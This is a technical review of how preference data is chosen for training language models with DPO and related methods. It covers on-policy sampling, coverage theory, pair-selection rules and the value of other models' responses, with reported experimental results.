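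In a summarisation test, Xia and colleagues gave the AI judge a bias towards long summaries and used Claude Haiku 5.5 in place of human labellers. With Haiku also judging the results, DPO on the mixed labels won 71.8% of comparisons against reference summaries. Correcting the labels without weights raised this to 74.0%, and adding the estimated weights raised it to 74.6%. Across three versions of the method and two judges, the weights raised the win rate every time, by 0.5 to 1.9 points, but most of these gains are within the margin of error and each policy came from a single training run. Two of the versions also multiply the weights by the current policy's ratio and clip the result to between 0.8 and 1.25. Widening that range to 0.7–1.43 lowered the win rates of both.

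## How should new responses be chosen once training is under way?

Importance weights can change how much each example in an old dataset counts, but they cannot add responses that the dataset lacks. A developer who can still pay for labels can have the partly trained policy generate new responses, ask labellers to compare them, and train again. How much labelling this saves depends on how often the starting model already gives good answers and on the rule for choosing the two responses in each pair.

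### Why later batches are worth more

In the four-answer example with β = 0.5, 1,000 pairs from π_ref measure D's reward with a standard error of 0.8. An error of that size can lower D's share under the new policy to 10% or raise it to 72%, but D is no longer rare in either case. Another 1,000 pairs, this time from the new policy, would measure D's reward with a standard error of 0.19 if D's share is 10% and 0.13 if it is 72%. Reaching 0.19 with pairs from π_ref would take about 18,000 of them.

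In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim and colleagues call this effect coverage improvement and prove it for plain DPO, with no added reward for exploration. In each round, the latest policy generates a batch of pairs, and DPO fits a new policy to that batch, always using the original π_ref.

The proof covers linear softmax policies, π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(θ·φ(x,y)), where φ is a known list of features. The target must be one of these policies, and labels must follow Bradley–Terry. Let r_k be the distance between the parameters after k rounds and those of the target. Let C(r) be the coverage constant, measured on features, for the worst policy within distance r of the target. It equals 1 at r = 0 and is never more than e^(2r). With a batch of n pairs, the next distance satisfies

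$$r_{k+1}^2\ \lesssim\ \frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

apart from factors for the number of features, their covariance and the range of the rewards. A smaller distance means a smaller C, which makes the following step more accurate. The table follows this recursion from a distance of 4 with batches of 3,000 pairs. It uses the worst case C(r) = e^(2r) and sets the other factors to one.

| Round | Distance before | C | Distance after |
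|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2,981 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 7.3 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 1.1 | 0.019 |

If all 9,000 pairs had come from the starting policy, the distance would have been 0.58. Reducing it to 0.019 by sampling only from that policy would take 8.1 million pairs.

Written as totals, with R for the starting distance, C for C(R) and ε for the final one, the two requirements are

$$n_{\text{offline}}\ \gtrsim\ \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{on-policy}}\ \approx\ \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\ C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

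The offline figure is a lower bound, so no method that draws all its pairs from the starting policy can use fewer in the worst case. Kim and colleagues prove this with a starting policy that almost never gives some of the answers the target gives often. They summarize the number of pairs needed on-policy as C·ln(1/ε), but this omits the first term, which dominates when the required accuracy is high. With R = 4 and C = 2,981, reaching ε = 0.1 takes about 300,000 pairs offline and 11,000 on-policy. Reaching ε = 0.01 takes 30 million and 160,000, and for smaller ε, on-policy sampling continues to need fewer pairs by a factor of C/R², or about 186.

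Two conditions limit the result. Every batch must contain at least about C pairs, plus more to account for the number of features. The penalty β must also be roughly 1/R, which amounts to requiring bounded rewards. Otherwise, the batch size has to grow exponentially with the range of the rewards.

Varying the batch size can also reduce the total number of labels needed. If C(r) grows faster than r², the batches can shrink from round to round until a large final one, and the total is then about the size of the first and last batches combined. Labels are therefore most useful at the beginning, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when the remaining error is mostly noise.

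### Does it work on language models?

Kim and colleagues first tested on-policy DPO on the Reddit summaries, with a small Pythia model as the policy and a larger one labeling the pairs. One arm trained on fresh pairs in each of five rounds, while the other made five passes over the first round's pairs. Averaged over five runs, the arm with fresh pairs kept improving, while the arm that reused pairs stalled early and then got worse.

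In a test on general chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and then 45.4% over three on-policy rounds. It was 41.3% after three passes over a fixed set.

These comparisons hold the number of passes constant, but not the number of labels. The on-policy arm had three times as many labelled pairs in the chat test and five times as many for summaries, so some of its lead may come from more data. A fairer control would draw new pairs from the starting model in every round. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) includes such a control. After three rounds, the policy trained on pairs from the reference model beat that model in 73.3% of comparisons on Safe-RLHF, a set of safety-related prompts, while the policy trained on its own pairs beat it in 78.3%. On a second set of prompts,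 the rates were 79.0% and 83.5%. So a gain of about five points remains, although the reward model that labelled the pairs also judged the comparisons.

New responses can be sampled without also updating the reference model, and Kim and colleagues advise against updating it. REBEL, which fits differences in reward scores instead of choices, measures each update from the previous policy. Each round therefore multiplies the policy's probabilities by another exponential factor, and the policy drifts towards a single answer. In their chat test, REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and was 42.9% in the fifth. A version that subtracts the reward already learned reached 44.1% in the fifth round and was still rising. The differences are small but in the predicted direction.

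### What the first batch must already contain

Coverage cannot improve until the first batch provides some information about the target, which takes about C pairs. Suppose the starting model gives a certain answer once in a million tries, and that answer is three points better than everything else. At β = 0.1, the target policy would give it almost every time. But 1,000 pairs have only a 0.2% chance of containing it, and without it the next policy moves towards the best of the sampled answers. The ideal answer's probability can stay at one in a million for many rounds unless the network generalises to it.

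Exploration methods try to shorten this wait. In 2024, Xie, Foster and colleagues proposed a well-known example, Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO). It samples one response from the current policy and one from the reference model, and adds an optimistic term to the DPO loss. This term lowers the probability of responses typical of the reference model unless the comparisons support them, which shifts probability to responses that labellers have rarely seen.

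This is the opposite of the pessimism in χPO and PEPO, which makes sense when the dataset is fixed. No new labels will correct an overrated response in that case, so it is safer to avoid it. Optimism makes sense when more labels are coming, because an overrated response will appear in the next batch and lose its comparison, which corrects the error.

Optimistic methods give the developer one more coefficient to set, and labellers spend time on unusual responses that mostly turn out to be bad. Kim and colleagues consider the objectives of such methods complex and often impractical. These methods also still rely on the policy to generate the responses. An optimistic term can push the policy towards unfamiliar text, but there are vastly more unfamiliar responses than good ones.

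### Designing the responses in advance

Statisticians have a standard tool for choosing informative measurements, the G-optimal design. It is the distribution over possible measurements that minimizes the largest prediction variance. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that, for d features, this minimum is exactly d, in units of the noise. If length were the only trait that mattered, the design would use the shortest and longest possible responses half the time each. If the four answers A to D have nothing in common, it uses each a quarter of the time, so 44% of pairs contain D instead of 2%.

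Kim and colleagues adapt this to comparisons. They centre the features within each prompt, because only differences between responses to the same prompt matter, and then choose how often to use each prompt. Half of the data come from this fixed design and half from the current policy. In the first round, data from the design measure every direction well enough that the resulting policy covers the target. In the second round, samples from that policy make the estimate precise. Two rounds of about dR²/ε² pairs are enough, and this number no longer depends on C.

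To use the design, a developer would need to know the relevant features, solve a design problem for every prompt and obtain responses with the prescribed features, including responses the model would never write. Kim and colleagues don't test the design on a language model. Their work supports the idea that well-chosen offline responses can replace exploration in principle, but it offers little practical guidance on producing them.

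### Samplers that tilt the pair

An approach that takes less compute is to keep sampling from the policy but make the two responses differ more. Shi and colleagues arrive at it from the gradient of the DPO loss, which is proportional to the error in the predicted chance of winning rather than the error in the reward. When one response is much better than the other, a large error in the reward gap causes only a small error in the chance of winning. For example, if the true reward gap is four points and the policy implies three, the predicted chance of winning is 95% and the true chance is 98%. Training therefore corrects such pairs slowly.

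To compensate, they sample each pair in proportion to the inverse slope of the logistic function. For a pair with reward gap z this is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(z)}=2+e^{z}+e^{-z}$$

A mixture of two samplers produces the constant and the exponential terms. The first sampler draws both responses uniformly from the set of all responses, which gives the constant. The second gives the exponentials. It draws one response with probability proportional to (π/π_ref)^β, which favours responses whose probability has risen since the start of training, and draws the other in a way that favours responses whose probability has fallen.

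The theorems assume that every response has its own parameter, that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the exact gradient is available. After T steps, the largest error in any reward difference is then at most 0.588^T with uniform sampling and 0.611^(2^T − 1) with the mixture. After five steps, these bounds are 0.07 and about 0.0000002. With noisy gradients, which every real dataset produces, the mixture is only guaranteed to reduce the error to a small multiple of the noise, and Shi and colleagues leave open whether uniform sampling does worse. The faster rate therefore describes optimisation and doesn't show how many labels are needed.

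Uniform sampling over text would produce gibberish, so the practical version samples from the current policy instead. Some pairs are two plain samples. In the rest, one response comes from a distribution proportional to π^(3/2)·π_ref^(−1/2) and the other from one proportional to π^(1/2)·π_ref^(1/2). A program can approximate both distributions by mixing the two models' scores for each token. In the tests described above, this sampler had a win rate of 80.7% on Safe-RLHF, against 78.3% for two plain samples. On the other prompts the rates were 84.4% and 83.5%, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

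Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, derive almost the same rule from a different starting point. Half the time, PILAF takes two plain samples from the policy. Otherwise it takes one response from each of

$$\pi^{+}\propto\pi\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta},\qquad \pi^{-}\propto\pi\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}\right)^{\beta}$$

PILAF's exponents exactly match those of Shi and colleagues at β = 0.5, but PILAF tilts the pair much less at the more usual β = 0.1.

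Feng and colleagues note that the preference loss rewards accurate predictions on the sampled pairs, while the aim is to maximize J, the true reward minus the KL penalty. With PILAF's sampling, the gradients of the loss and of J agree except for second-order terms. The estimation error is also smallest in the directions where a mistake would reduce J the most.

Both results hold for an exact version of the algorithm, which weights the prompts and calculates how often to use the tilted pair. It always uses that pair at least half the time. In the four-answer example at β = 0.5, it uses the pair 67% of the time once the policy has reached the target. The practical algorithm fixes the share at one half.

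The next table compares the rules partway through training in that example. The current policy produces A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.26, 0.36, 0.29 and 0.09, which are the target probabilities for β = 1.

| Rule | Pairs containing D | Pairs comparing C with D |
|---|---|---|
| Two from π_ref | 2% | 0.2% |
| One from the policy, one from π_ref | 10% | 1.1% |
| Two from the policy | 17% | 5.1% |
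| PILAF | 19% | 4.9% |
| Best and worst of five from the policy | 37% | 0.6% |
| Two uniform draws | 44% | 12.5% |

XPO pairs a response from the policy with one from the reference model. Half of the responses therefore come from the old distribution, and D appears less often than it would in two plain samples from the policy. PILAF's pairs look much like plain ones here, so any advantage must come from how it matches responses rather than from finding rare ones.

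Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's dialogue prompts, using a reward model as the labeller. One test covered the second of two large rounds, and the other collected new pairs at every step. The table gives J at β = 0.1, scored by the same reward model, and higher is better. Sampling effort is given relative to a plain response, which counts as one.

| Rule | Sampling cost per pair | Second round | Every step |
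|---|---|---|---|
| Two from the policy | 2 | −13.68 | −7.11 |
| Top and bottom of eight | 8 | −13.37 | −6.77 |
| Policy against π_ref, optimistic loss | 2 | −12.80 | −8.07 |
| PILAF | 3 | −12.30 | −6.42 |

(For the optimistic method in the last column, the paper prints −8.96, but its reward and divergence give −8.07.)

PILAF came first in both tests. It beat plain sampling mainly by staying closer to the reference model. In the test with new pairs at every step, its reward was nearly the same as plain sampling's (−4.88 against −4.96), but its KL divergence was 15 instead of 22. The runner-up in each test stayed even closer to the reference model but earned a lower reward. In the second-round test, PILAF matched the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. Each pair takes one and a half times as much computation to generate, so the total computation for generating pairs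 falls by only about a tenth, while the amount of labelling falls by 40%. The method is therefore most attractive when people do the labelling, a case that Feng and colleagues leave to future work.

The optimistic method had the lowest reward in both tests, and it scored well on the objective in the second round because its divergence was small. These results are weak evidence against exploration, because the tests do not separately measure behaviour that the starting model almost never shows.

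### Best against worst, and which half of the pair matters

The most popular selection rule is to generate several responses, score them with a reward model and pair the best with the worst. A wide gap in score makes the label more reliable, and the winner is better than a typical sample. The drawback, as the four-answer table shows, is that the policy learns to avoid A and B but learns very little about choosing between C and D. With five samples, over a third of the pairs contain D, but the worst of the five is A or B 99% of the time.

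Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, asked whether the winner or the loser contributes more. Suppose the winners come from a distribution π_w and the losers, independently, from π_l. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For two responses y and y', the data contain y as the winner and y' as the loser with probability π_w(y)π_l(y'), and the reverse with probability π_w(y')π_l(y). DPO reproduces these odds exactly if its implied reward, β log(π/π_ref), equals log(π_w/π_l). This holds without assuming that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

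Independence is the hardest condition to meet. It holds when a dataset takes all its winners from one model and all its losers from another, but it fails when a labeller picks the winner from two samples, because whether a response wins then depends on its opponent. With such labels in the four-answer example, the formula at β = 1 gives 0.29, 0.36, 0.27 and 0.07, while the loss is actually minimised at the target, 0.26, 0.36, 0.29 and 0.09.

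DPO's formula allows a policy to do much better than the chosen responses it learns from. Pan and colleagues, however, conclude that the quality of those responses limits what DPO can achieve. Their clearest case is β = 1 with losers from π_ref, where the formula returns π_w and the policy imitates the winners. At β = 0.1 the formula raises the ratio to the tenth power, so a response twice as common among winners as among losers becomes about a thousand times more likely relative to one that is equally common in both. In the four-answer example with pairs from π_ref, the winners have an average reward of 0.71, while the target at β = 0.5 averages 2.05. Evidence for such a limit therefore has to come from experiments.

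Pan and colleagues used the Tülu 3 project's supervised fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B and existing responses to two sets of prompts. A reward model ranked five responses per prompt from best to worst. The table gives the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate, which was 12.7% before preference training.

| Chosen and rejected | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Low and worst | 15.2% | 25.8% |
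| Medium and worst | 17.0% | 26.7% |
| High and worst | 17.4% | 30.9% |
| Best and worst | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| Best and low | 19.2% | 34.5% |
| Best and medium | 19.3% | 34.2% |
| Best and high | 19.6% | 33.6% |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response from low to best quality added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response from high to worst quality added 2.9. But training on the Open Assistant pairs lowered scores in every condition on a test of following precise instructions.

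In the first four rows, the chosen response improves and the gap between the two responses also widens, so another experiment varied these separately. With the average gap held roughly constant, improving the chosen responses raised the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0% when the gap was large, and from 21.3% to 28.4% when it was small. With the chosen responses held fixed, a wider gap added only 1.4 points in one dataset and 0.8 in another. This is good evidence that pairing the best response with the worst helps mainly by improving the chosen response. Pan and colleagues also point to an earlier study in which pairing the best response with a random one worked about as well.

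They also examined a form of online training in which the winners stay fixed and the losers come from the current policy. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over a policy's own samples, so the pushes against the losers largely cancel as long as β is small. The method then approximates supervised training on the winners with a KL penalty. The experimental results are consistent with this. Online DPO scored 37.6% on UltraFeedback and supervised training on the same winners scored 35.8%, while on Open Assistant 2 the scores were 19.0% and 18.7%. A developer who plans to refresh only the rejected responses may get most of the benefit from supervised training on the winners, without any comparisons.

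A small share of on-policy responses can still help. Pan and colleagues mixed in the policy's own responses as losers. A 10% share raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% with good winners, and from 25.8% to 27.7% with poor ones. A 20% share did no better, and they did not try larger shares. Truthfulness fell by about two points with good winners.

Random pairs can work slightly better than best-against-worst pairs, although the evidence so far would favour choosing the best response available, and usually the worst with it. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) compares the two for DPO, one of the baselines for its own method. For each prompt, the researchers generated six responses from the model before training and paired either the best with the worst or two at random. They tuned the training settings separately for each approach. With a Llama model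 on a dataset called Magpie-Air, the average reward rose from 0.152 to 0.180 with random pairs and to 0.176 with best-against-worst pairs.

Best-against-worst pairs led to higher test reward than random pairs in six of eight cases, which covered two models and two datasets, each with and without extra supervised training. After a correction for length, random pairs led in all four cases on Magpie-Air and in none on UltraFeedback. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

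The result conflicts with Pan and colleagues' findings less directly than it seems to. Their best responses came from a pool that included other models, so the policy could learn something new from a better winner. The best of six samples from the policy itself is only a somewhat better version of what it already writes. Random pairs also include comparisons between middling and good responses, which extreme pairs leave out, and this may be why random pairs sometimes work better.

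### Scoring a pair before training on it

A developer with a pool of responses could try to rate each possible pair directly. The measure that Huang and Goyal used to select pairs, the distance-calibrated reward margin or DCRM, is

$$\text{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(\Delta r)-\tfrac12}{e+p+1}$$

Δr is the difference between the two responses' scores from a reward model. The edit distance e is the number of token changes needed to turn one response into the other, and p is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under π_ref. A high value means that a small rewrite makes a large improvement.

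A pair with a reward margin of 0.03, an edit distance of 400 and a log-probability difference of 30 has a DCRM of 0.0075/431, or 0.000017. A second pair has a smaller margin of 0.025, but its edit distance is 200 and its log-probability difference is 20. Its DCRM is higher, at 0.000028, so it would be the pair to keep.

Across the training runs, a dataset's average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement in AlpacaEval win rate. The correlations were somewhat weaker for each component alone: 0.43 for the reward margin, −0.51 for the edit distance and −0.55 for the log-probability difference. Part of DCRM's correlation may reflect where the responses came from, because pairs from a single model are more alike than pairs from two models.

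Selecting pairs from a fixed pool is a better test of DCRM. With Llama-3.2-1B's own responses, choosing pairs by DCRM gave a win rate of 24.8%, compared with 22.8% for pairing the best response with the worst. With Llama-2-7B's responses, both methods gave 22.4%, probably because the responses were already similar. Leaving edit distance out of the DCRM formula raised the win rate with these responses to 24.0%, so the exact form of the measure is not well established.

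DCRM also differs from the statistical theory in favouring pairs with similar texts and a clear difference in quality. Under Bradley–Terry, a comparison carries the most information when the two responses are about equally good and differ widely in their traits, and Feng and colleagues recommend such pairs.

The theory assumes that the model can represent the true reward and that there are enough labels to average out the noise, so that the model eventually gives irrelevant differences no weight. When each prompt gets only one label, from a reward model, the label on a nearly even pair mostly reflects the reward model's errors, and the model being trained may learn any irrelevant difference as a shortcut. Pairs of dissimilar responses that are close in quality therefore suit a developer who collects many human judgments on the same traits, while DCRM is the more sensible guide for a single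 pass over automatically labelled pairs.

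## When do other models' outputs teach as well as the policy's own?

Training on other models' responses is inexpensive and often works. In some experiments, these responses improve a policy more than its own do, while in others they add almost nothing or make it worse. Much of this variation depends on how good the policy already is compared with the models that wrote the responses, and on the quality gap between the two responses in a pair.

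### Fresh pairs against a fixed dataset

Much of the evidence for on-policy data comes from experiments that Tang and colleagues ran in 2024 on small T5 models (770 million parameters). Their four tasks were summarisation, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and chat comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between models' answers. They trained with IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the difference between a pair's two log ratios towards a fixed target. Offline runs used a fixed set of pairs. Online runs used new pairs sampled from the current policy and labelled by a preference model trained on that fixed set. A much larger preference model labelled the fixed set and judged the final policies in place of people.

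At the same KL divergence from the supervised model, the online policies generally won more comparisons, and their best checkpoints were better on all four tasks.

To test whether this advantage came from coverage, the researchers saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on those pairs offline. Training on them in the original order reproduces the online run exactly. Shuffling keeps the same responses and labels, but the policy trains on many of them long before or after it would have generated them. On most tasks, the shuffled data did little better than ordinary offline data. Light shuffling didn't hurt performance, so the pairs only need to be roughly on-policy.

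Tang and colleagues also tested the effect of response quality. They drew both responses from the final online policy, had the large preference model label them, and trained offline from the supervised model. The win rate stayed low, although these responses were far better than the supervised model's own. Pairing responses from steps 800 and 4,000 of the online run gave more contrast but didn't help much either. Pairing the supervised model's responses with those from step 800 worked better, and they conclude that closeness to the starting model matters most.

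The online policies wrote better responses than the offline policies, but ranking skill did not explain the gap. The online policies ranked only about half of the fixed pairs correctly, compared with 60% to 70% for the offline policies.

### What can defenders of coverage answer?

In the shuffling experiment, the order of the pairs affected where a small network ended up after a few thousand training steps. This is a problem for the simplest coverage account, in which only the set of sampled responses matters. But the coverage theorems describe policies that fit the data accurately, not the path that training takes. An account based on coverage improvement, in which each batch has to suit the current policy, fits the result better.

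The quality result may support the coverage account. In theory, IPO should produce a policy that improves on the one that generated the pairs. Tang and colleagues suspect that this prediction failed because the theory assumes data with full support. In the four-answer example, suppose every pair compares the two good answers, C and D. The DPO loss then fixes the ratio between them but doesn't train the policy to give the bad answers, A and B, less often. If C and D keep their combined share of 10%, the average reward at β = 1 rises only from 0.51 to 0.52, compared with 1.20 for the target policy.

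Some other results also favor the coverage explanation. On the Chatbot Arena task, training on the shuffled data worked nearly as well as online training. The same was true when plain imitation of the winner in each pair replaced IPO. With policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters, the shuffled data came closer to matching online training on two of three tasks, although the ordinary offline data closed the gap more slowly.

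The experiment also provides less evidence about other models' outputs than readers often assume. Before preference training, the researchers fine-tuned the starting model on all the responses in the dataset, both winners and losers. The offline pairs were therefore close to on-policy at the start, and the experiment mainly compared fresh pairs with stale ones.

### A model that learned more from others

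*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the two sources by training three models for two rounds of DPO, using either the model's own responses or the UltraFeedback responses in each round. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both sets of responses. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Source in each round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
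|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Others | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Others, then others | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Others, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own, then others | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

In the first round, Llama gained 9.5 points from its own responses and 3.1 from the others. Zephyr gained more from the others (12.7 points) than from its own (5.6). Phi-2's score fell when it trained on its own responses. Meta had already trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences, while this version of Zephyr had only had supervised training.

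Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. In the first, preference injection, the policy rarely writes anything the labeller likes, so it needs diverse examples to learn what good responses look like. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it can already write good responses, and the quality of the examples matters more than their diversity.

One experiment separated the effects of response quality and diversity from those of on-policy sampling by training Zephyr on responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These responses were off-policy for Zephyr, and they were better but less diverse than the UltraFeedback responses. In the first round, they raised Zephyr's length-adjusted win rate by 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own responses did. In a round that followed training on UltraFeedback, they raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback data and 12.5 for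 Zephyr's own responses. Without the length adjustment, the Llama responses and Zephyr's own both led to a win rate of about 37%.

This is the most informative experiment in the paper because it shows that a model can learn less from a better outside source than from a worse one. It doesn't establish that diversity is the reason, though. UltraFeedback's responses come from both strong and weak models, so its pairs probably also differ more in quality than two samples from Llama do, and the experiment doesn't vary diversity and the quality gap separately.

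### Can a developer tell in advance which source to use?

Sun and colleagues also propose a test for choosing the source. They imagine an ideal distribution that gives each response a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, and ask whether the policy or the outside pool is closer to it. They assume that responses from the two sources differ so much that each source gives its own responses the higher probability. Under that assumption, counting wins is enough to tell which source is closer. For each prompt, the labeller compares each of two policy responses with each of two pool responses, making four comparisons. If the pool wins more than half of them, the developer should train on the pool.

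The policy's own responses won 62% of comparisons for Llama, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2, so the test picks the right source for each in the first round. (The paper's table caption inverts the ratio, but its algorithm and conclusions require the ratio used here.) With Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B added, the test picks the better source for 14 of 15 DPO starting points. It fails for Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. Zephyr's own responses won 58% of comparisons, but training on them added only 5.5 points, while training on the outside data added 8.5.

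Fourteen out of 15 is weaker support than it sounds, because nine of the cases come from Phi-2, Qwen and Pythia, whose win rates never exceeded 10%. In eight of those nine, the two sources differed by less than two points, which is hard to distinguish from noise on a benchmark with 805 prompts. The support therefore comes mainly from Llama and Zephyr, on one benchmark with one labeller. With another loss, SLiC-HF, Llama's own responses were the right choice for a second round according to the test, but the win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7%.

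The test is still a reasonable first check, since it amounts to using the source whose responses the labeller prefers. But it compares only average quality, so it can't explain why Zephyr learned less from the better Llama responses than from UltraFeedback. Two clear cases are also too few to support a general division into stages.

### Training a larger model on a smaller one's answers

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) report a more negative result for outside data. They trained EuroLLM-9B in seven European languages. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses, scored them with a reward model, and paired the best with one scoring about two standard deviations below the average. They then repeated the procedure with responses from aya-3B, a smaller model, and measured the change on language and knowledge tests.

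With the smaller model's responses, EuroLLM gained at most 1.7 points over its baseline in any language. On-policy training achieved more, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the source of the responses rather than their quality. Their results support only a weaker claim. The 1.7-point gain was in Danish, where EuroLLM's own responses gave only 1.0 to 1.1 points. When the researchers trained a separate policy for each language, the average gain was 0.7 points with the policy's own responses and 0.1 with aya's, but both averages are 0.2 if Italian is excluded.

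The Italian gain of 3.6 points came almost entirely from one of three tests, on which the score rose from 52.6 to 62.0. When the researchers trained on all the languages together, that score barely changed, at 52.4. EuroLLM's own responses still produced a slightly larger average gain in this joint training, 0.4 points against 0.2.

The only outside source, aya-3B, was also much weaker than the policy, EuroLLM. They scored 48.4 and 65.0 in Danish before training, so the experiment can't separate the effect of off-policy responses from the effect of low-quality ones. In a Danish test, online DPO, which samples new responses during training, stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline, while training on fixed pairs of the policy's own responses gained about 0.6. The online runs used only 16 responses per prompt, and Zhang and colleagues call the result suggestive.

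### How two weak answers can improve a strong model

Responses from a weak model can still be useful for training. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* proposes that a policy can learn from the difference between two responses even if neither is better than what it already writes. In a simple experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct started with an average of 5.9 bold headings per response. Supervised training on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs where a response with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81, so that nearly every word became a heading. When the preference was reversed, the average fell to 1.1, and when both responses had three headings, it barely changed, at 6.1.

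The formula for DPO with independent winners and losers predicts this kind of extrapolation, because it multiplies π_ref by a power of the ratio π_w/π_l. For example, suppose a strong policy gives A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.30. If the winners come from the same weak distribution as before (0.60, 0.30, 0.09, 0.01) and the losers from a weaker one (0.80, 0.17, 0.029, 0.001), then at β = 1 the strong policy's share of D rises from 30% to 64%, although neither source gives D more than 1% of the time. Measuring the ratio for D would take a large dataset, because D is rare in both sources.

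Training the Tülu 3 project's supervised 8-billion-parameter model on pairs that always ranked Qwen 2.5 3B's answer above Qwen 2.5 1.5B's raised its average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training it on the project's own preference data, which used responses from much larger models and GPT-4o as the judge, raised the average to 63.0. Even pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B Qwen models raised it to 59.3, although the 1.5B model scored 45.8.

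The 3B model outscored the policy on a mathematics benchmark, 63.1 to 31.2, so some of the policy's improvement there, to 42.6, may be ordinary learning from a better teacher. Pairs of Llama models give clearer evidence that a policy can learn from a weaker model's answers. In one pair, Llama-3.2-3B scored slightly below the policy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but training on its answers still raised the policy's accuracy from 76.0% to 81.5%.

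The researchers then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, using GPT-4o's ratings on a five-point scale to measure the quality gap in each pair. Results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Once the preferred responses were about as good as the policy's own, making them better added little. Two pairings, which preferred the 72B model's responses to those of the 32B and 14B models, made results worse. In these cases, DPO made both the preferred and the rejected responses less likely, and the researchers suspect that the policy was learning to avoid good behaviour.

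### Why the errors of two teachers can cancel

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* includes a theorem for a much simpler learner, a linear classifier that answers yes or no. Each model is a vector of weights, and α is the cosine of its angle with the true weights. A model's accuracy is 1 − arccos(α)/π. A student with cosine α₀ learns to prefer the labels of a teacher with cosine α_c to those of a worse teacher with cosine α_r. If e is the part of each unit vector perpendicular to the truth, the student improves with high probability when

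$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;-\;\alpha_0\,e_0\cdot(e_c-e_r)\;>\;0$$

and the number of features is large enough. The first term is the useful signal from the gap between the teachers. The second is the damage when the difference in their errors points the same way as the student's own error.

Suppose the student has a cosine of α₀ = 0.8 (about 80% accuracy) and the teachers have cosines of 0.5 and 0.3 (67% and 60% accuracy). The useful term is then 0.072. If all the errors point in random directions, the second term averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 for 100 features and 0.02 for 1,000. The condition therefore fails about one time in eight with 100 features and almost never with 1,000. Training also has to stop early enough, because the student eventually starts to fit the teachers' errors.

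The assumption that errors are random is the one most likely to fail for language models, because they learn from similar text and share many tendencies. If the better teacher shares the student's faults and the worse teacher doesn't, training can make those faults worse.

### What Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 found when mixing sources

In *Tulu 3*, adding pairs with one response from the supervised model to pairs written entirely by other models, on the same prompts, raised the average benchmark score. The final mixture beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the 8B model and by 3.3 for the 70B model. The developers suggest that UltraFeedback helped the larger model less because weaker models had written most of the responses in UltraFeedback. This fits the idea that a source's value depends on the policy, though the mixtures also differed in their prompts.

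In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested that mixture and four other public datasets on a Llama model and a Qwen model with the same supervised training. The Tülu mixture gave the largest average gains, 3.9 points for Llama and 3.0 for Qwen, while HelpSteer, a smaller dataset, added less than half a point to each. About 7% of the Tülu pairs include a response from a model much like the Llama one. Qwen gained nearly as much as Llama, so these near-on-policy responses can't explain most of the improvement.

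*Olmo 3* reports a more direct comparison for the version of its model that answers without long reasoning. The table gives averages over nine benchmarks.

| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 51.9 |
| Previous model's preference data | 55.5 |
| Newer response models, GPT-4.1 as judge | 55.4 |
| The same, always including weaker models | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response as the loser | 57.4 |
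| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 57.6 |
| Both kinds combined | 60.4 |

Using better models to generate responses and a better judge brought no improvement until the developers deliberately made the losing responses worse. They think the newer models were all so good that the winning and losing responses hardly differed. Training on the judged pairs and the Qwen pairs together scored 2.8 points higher than training on the Qwen pairs alone, but about two thirds of that gain came from a single reasoning benchmark.

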